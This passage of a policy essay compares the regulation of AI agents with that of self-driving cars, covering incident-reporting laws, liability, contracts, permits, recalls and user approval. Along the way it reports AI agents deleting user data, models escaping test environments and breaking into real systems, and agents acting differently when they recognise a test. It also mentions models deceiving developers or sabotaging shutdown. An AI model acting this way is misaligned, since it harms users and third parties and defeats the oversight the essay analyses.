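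Neither account comes from an official investigation, but similar stories are common. An AI asked to renumber some pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes (Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such accidents, so it benefits from a high count.

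All three victims lost data, and nobody was hurt. Most of the new rules on AI apply only to much worse events than these.

### The law in December 2026

| Law | Date | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents |
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Defendants cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
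| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with faster reports |
| EU AI Act | In stages from 2025 to 2028 | Duties on general-purpose models now, on most high-risk systems later |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makers of defective software pay without proof of fault |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have made it easier to prove negligence |

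SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines by the computing power that went into training them. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
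- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Neither deletion comes close to the threshold in SB 53. For property damage, that threshold is $1 billion, a million times the $1,000 at which NHTSA requires robotaxi companies to report a crash.

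New York's law allows 72 hours instead of 15 days. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both states' definitions generally require actual harm, except in cases of deception. A June 2026 federal draft doesn't require harm, but it leaves out deception.

AB 316 is more useful to ordinary victims. If an AI system harms somebody, a company that developed, modified or used it cannot defend itself in a California court by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, whose website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about fares in 2022. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under AB 316, a defendant can still use other defences, such as arguing that it did not cause the harm or that the victim was partly to blame. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic could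 cite the stray key in its defence.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to property. Stricter duties on high-risk systems, such as record-keeping and human oversight, were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. These duties usually wouldn't apply to a coding agent, because the Act defines high risk mainly by use, such as hiring or credit scoring.

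The Product Liability Directive starts to apply within days. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on the maker's own servers. Many people injured by automated cars can't afford to prove a defect. To address this problem, the directive lets a court order the maker to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

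However, the directive compensates people, not businesses, and excludes data used for professional purposes. A family could claim for photographs that an agent deleted, but the TV producers could not claim for their loss, and a professor who lost lecture notes probably could not either. The AI Liability Directive might have helped the producers and the professor by making negligence easier to prove, but the European Commission abandoned it after governments and the Parliament failed to agree.

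### What the contract leaves to the customer

For most customers, the contract determines who bears the loss. Suppliers of AI services typically provide them "as is", exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and cap any other liability at roughly what the customer has recently paid. If the cap is 12 months of fees, a firm paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, even if rebuilding its database cost $500,000. Business contracts often also make the customer responsible for how it uses the output.

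These terms have a sensible basis, because only the customer can see whether it keeps backups. A supplier that had to insure every database its agent worked on would charge much more, and careful customers would pay for the losses of careless ones. But the cap also leaves the supplier with little financial reason to prevent a rare, expensive mistake, apart from the risk of losing customers.

A contract binds only those who agree to it. If an agent wipes a hotel's bookings, the guests could sue both the hotel and the developer, because they never accepted the developer's terms. But American courts usually refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, where nobody was hurt and no physical property was damaged. That rule would not block a claim by a pedestrian whose leg was broken by a self-driving car.

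### Three bills and the fight over state law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Standard for release | Who tests the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
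| MONITOR Act | The government must approve each advanced model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It is the only one of the three with a formal Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once.

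None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the summer. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate their use (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). According to an explanatory document from Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, the draft would have "federalized" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsored in July, also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

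Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to the June draft because it would stop states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones, as they can now. The case for one national rule is still better for AI models than for robotaxis, because a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a single state's rule on training could bind the whole country. The June draft would also have replaced the state laws with federal duties and fines of up to $1 million a day, whereas this year's SELF DRIVE Act offered no federal driving standard in exchange. But Carson is right about the timing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how states have passed AI laws despite a federal policy that treats burdensome regulation as an obstacle to winning the AI race. Congress has not passed any. Eleven AI bills got through committee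 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Permits

Governments have six main tools for controlling automated cars and compensating their victims. Each has a rough equivalent for agents.

| For cars | Nearest equivalent for agents |
| --- | --- |
| Permit | Government review of a model before release |
| Crash report | Incident report to a state or the EU |
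| Recall | A new version, or withdrawal by the company that hosts the model |
| Traffic stop | Cutting off the agent's account or access key |
| Human supervisor | A user who approves each step |
| Liability | Contract, negligence and product liability |

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before wider release. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, Tom's Hardware reported. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the administration was in effect already requiring approval, and the MONITOR Act would put that practice into law. A developer that waits for approval today relies on an arrangement that the next administration could drop.

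A permit would work best against dangers that depend mainly on the model, such as the ability to break into computer networks, because officials can test for those before release. But they need enough staff, and NHTSA's missed deadlines are a good reason to take that problem seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework and concluded that its pre-release check would constrain developers only as far as CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could keep up with every frontier release. It also thought that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

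Permits would do much less to prevent deletions. California can approve a robotaxi for particular streets, speeds and weather, but PocketOS's loss depended on a key in the company's own code, which no examiner of Claude Opus could have known about. An agent's closest equivalent to those conditions is the set of files and accounts its user lets it access, which differs from user to user.

An agent can also reach every country on its first day. Waymo took years to expand from one city to 13 areas, so London could learn from San Francisco's problems. AI companies can expand gradually too, by starting with a few trusted customers, but no statute requires this.

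### Scrutiny by invitation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now does some of the checking that a permit office might do. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. The reviewers tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. The reviewers did not think Anthropic's report came close to ruling out misalignment.

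Anthropic let METR publish this serious criticism, though it had the right to redact or veto the review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Tesla, by contrast, had no veto when NHTSA called it an industry outlier.

That month Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR got better evidence, but less of it became public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping rival developers. METR could at least disclose the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in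 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) angrily rejects the comparison. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it accepts free use of those companies' models for research.

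The social ties are a fair worry, but METR's published disagreements suggest that they haven't stopped it from speaking out. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access, and no law would make it accept a replacement or act on METR's findings. Governments may soon change part of this. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

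### Crash reports

NHTSA collects reports of minor robotaxi crashes, but no agency does the same for ordinary damage by AI agents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public incident monitor, but its entry *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of a news article. A monitor that relies on news reports will miss incidents that companies keep secret.

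Pending bills would leave most of the gap open. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would require reports only of events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model sabotaging a shutdown order. It would exempt structured tests, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) identifies the same weakness in American policy generally, which has few ways to respond to serious incidents in testing that fall short of an imminent catastrophe.

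A lower threshold would help, but a developer can report only what it knows about, and an agent's mistakes are easier to overlook than a car crash. In August 2026, Anthropic found that one of its models had broken into a real company's systems in January, during a security test that a contractor had mistakenly connected to the internet. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

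The episode is encouraging in one respect, because a company that hosts an agent usually has a searchable record of every command, whereas Ford learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash from social media. But customers would have good reason to object if the company routinely searched their private work, and a reporting deadline that runs from when a developer discovers an incident gives developers an incentive not to look. NHTSA's order creates the same incentive for makers of privately owned cars.

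Even complete reports would not give a failure rate, because nobody counts an agent's tasks the way carmakers count miles. Cyera's 188 cases would mean one failure in about 5,300 jobs if agents had done a million comparable jobs, and one in 5.3 million if they had done a billion. Developers could publish the number of sessions they host, but a session spent renumbering a document would count the same as one spent running a database. A count of deletions, payments and other actions that are hard to undo would be a better denominator.

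AI incidents, like car crashes, also need to be investigated. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two experts whom Common Dreams identifies as Arnold and Llerena wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the breach, and that everyone who had investigated it had needed OpenAI's consent. They compared it to a plane crash, less severe but likely to recur, and called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. Congress has had to rely on outsiders too. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that they needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

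### Recalls

Of the tools for regulating cars, recalls could improve the most when applied to AI agents. Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus update on about 3,000 cars. A developer that hosts its model can change it for every user within hours, or switch it off.

An AI developer can also test a repair more easily than a carmaker can. Anthropic could rebuild the PocketOS task with a fake database, leave a key in the code, and run it 10,000 times. If the agent never deleted anything, the company could be about 95% confident that the failure rate in that situation was below three in 10,000. Tesla can't repeat a test with real cars and parked fire engines that many times. The fake database would have to be convincing, though, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently. An agent can also mistake real systems for a test, as Anthropic's models did when they were told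 they were in a simulation and broke into real systems.

No American agency has clear statutory power to order such a recall of an AI model. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. But shutting down an agent that thousands of companies depend on would also do harm, and officials may hesitate for the same reason a city would hesitate to ground its robotaxis.

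None of this works for a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone can download the file, copy it and run it on their own computers. The developer can release a safer version and ask people to switch, but it can't alter the copies or find out who has them. For these models, any check has to come before release, which strengthens the case for permits.

### Traffic stops

An officer who sees a robotaxi run a red light can identify it by its number plate, but an AI agent has no equivalent. When Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI identified its own models five days later. If the agent had belonged to somebody less willing to come forward, Hugging Face might still not know which model was involved.

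A website can block an agent, and a customer can revoke its access key. Either step stops an agent that keeps causing trouble, much as San Francisco can now order robotaxis out of an emergency zone. But neither would have been fast enough to save PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds, less than the 30 seconds California gives a robotaxi company to answer the phone.

Limits therefore have to be in place before the agent starts. A company can give the agent a key that lets it read the database but not delete anything, and keep the backups under a separate key. Database administrators restricted their human colleagues this way long before AI. The same limits work just as well on software, but no law requires them for agents.

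### The human who approves each step

A user who approves each of an agent's actions resembles the driver of a Level 2 car, and usually takes the blame for missing an error. The researchers Feng, McDonald and Zhang have proposed five levels of autonomy for agents, based on whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Unlike a car's level, an agent's can change in a moment. A programmer who tires of approving commands can often turn off the approval requests, which moves the same product from something like a Level 2 car to something like a Level 4 car.

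Supervision should work better for agents than for cars in one way, because an agent can wait while its user decides what to do, whereas a car keeps moving while its driver decides. An agent that asks permission to delete a database does nothing until the user answers, so the user can take an hour to find out what the command would do.

But people get bored with approving things, just as they do with watching the road. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 would cause serious damage, the user would see a dangerous request about once every 100 working days. By then, the user would probably be approving requests without reading them. Many users also can't judge the request, whereas any licensed driver knows what a red light means. The professor who wanted pages renumbered, for example, may not have known which command deletes a folder.

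User approval would work much better if agents asked only before actions that are hard to undo, because users would then see few enough requests to read them. Asking for approval of every action mainly lets the supplier blame the user, which is consistent with Elish's account of moral crumple zones.

### Liability

Widen and Koopman's proposal for cars, which would judge the software as if it were a human driver, also works well for AI agents. A careful database administrator would not use a key found in somebody else's code to delete a live database, so if an agent did this, a court could find its conduct negligent without examining the model. The court would then have to decide who pays. For a robotaxi, that is usually one company, but PocketOS's agent used one company's model and another company's tool, and its user had failed to restrict its access.

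AB 316 prevents each party from blaming the AI, but not from blaming the other parties. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would simplify matters for those third parties. The rule would be less fair to a developer whose customer had ignored clear warnings. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar weakness in the framework it reviewed, which relied on liability to enforce its other duties but stated liability only as a principle.

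Companies also face no general requirement to insure their agents. Most American states require drivers to carry insurance, so a person hit by a car can usually collect something, but a small firm whose agent deletes a client's records may have no money to compensate the client.

### Does the comparison hold?

The best argument for comparing agents with cars is legal rather than technical. Agents followed the same sequence as driver assistance: companies released the product with a warning that the user was responsible, people reported harm, and an argument followed about whether the user or the design was at fault. The questions that American governments put off for cars, such as who pays and what companies must disclose, are the same whether the software turns a steering wheel or types commands.

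The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a more reassuring lesson from cars in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Self-driving software needed many years on real roads to become reliable, and they expect AI to spread slowly in other fields where mistakes have serious consequences, which would give institutions time to adapt. Their argument may hold for hospitals and power stations, but it fits office software badly because a company can give an agent full access to its server in an afternoon, as the Swedish producers apparently did.

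Others would reject the comparison because it makes agents look too safe. A car crash kills a few people, and society can learn from it and carry on. American regulators could take years over Autopilot because the next crash was unlikely to be much worse than the last. Society may not be able to learn so gradually from an agent that can break into networks. Hashim makes this point about pace, calling even the SAFE AI Act's 18 months "a very, very long wait". The evidence so far is mixed. The worst public incidents were break-ins during tests, which were serious and costly but far below the state laws' thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. They do show that agents can harm people who never agreed to use them.

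The opposite objection is that agents are too useful to hold back. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, Tom's Hardware reported, and each month of delay would have left those flaws open for criminals to find. RAND made a similar argument about imperfect robotaxis, and it is a strong one. But a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, which is why the June order combined early government access with a clearing house for repairs.

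RAND could estimate the harm from delaying self-driving cars because the government counts road deaths. A similar estimate for agents would require a count of tasks and a human error rate for comparison, and nobody knows how often human administrators make errors such as deleting the wrong database.
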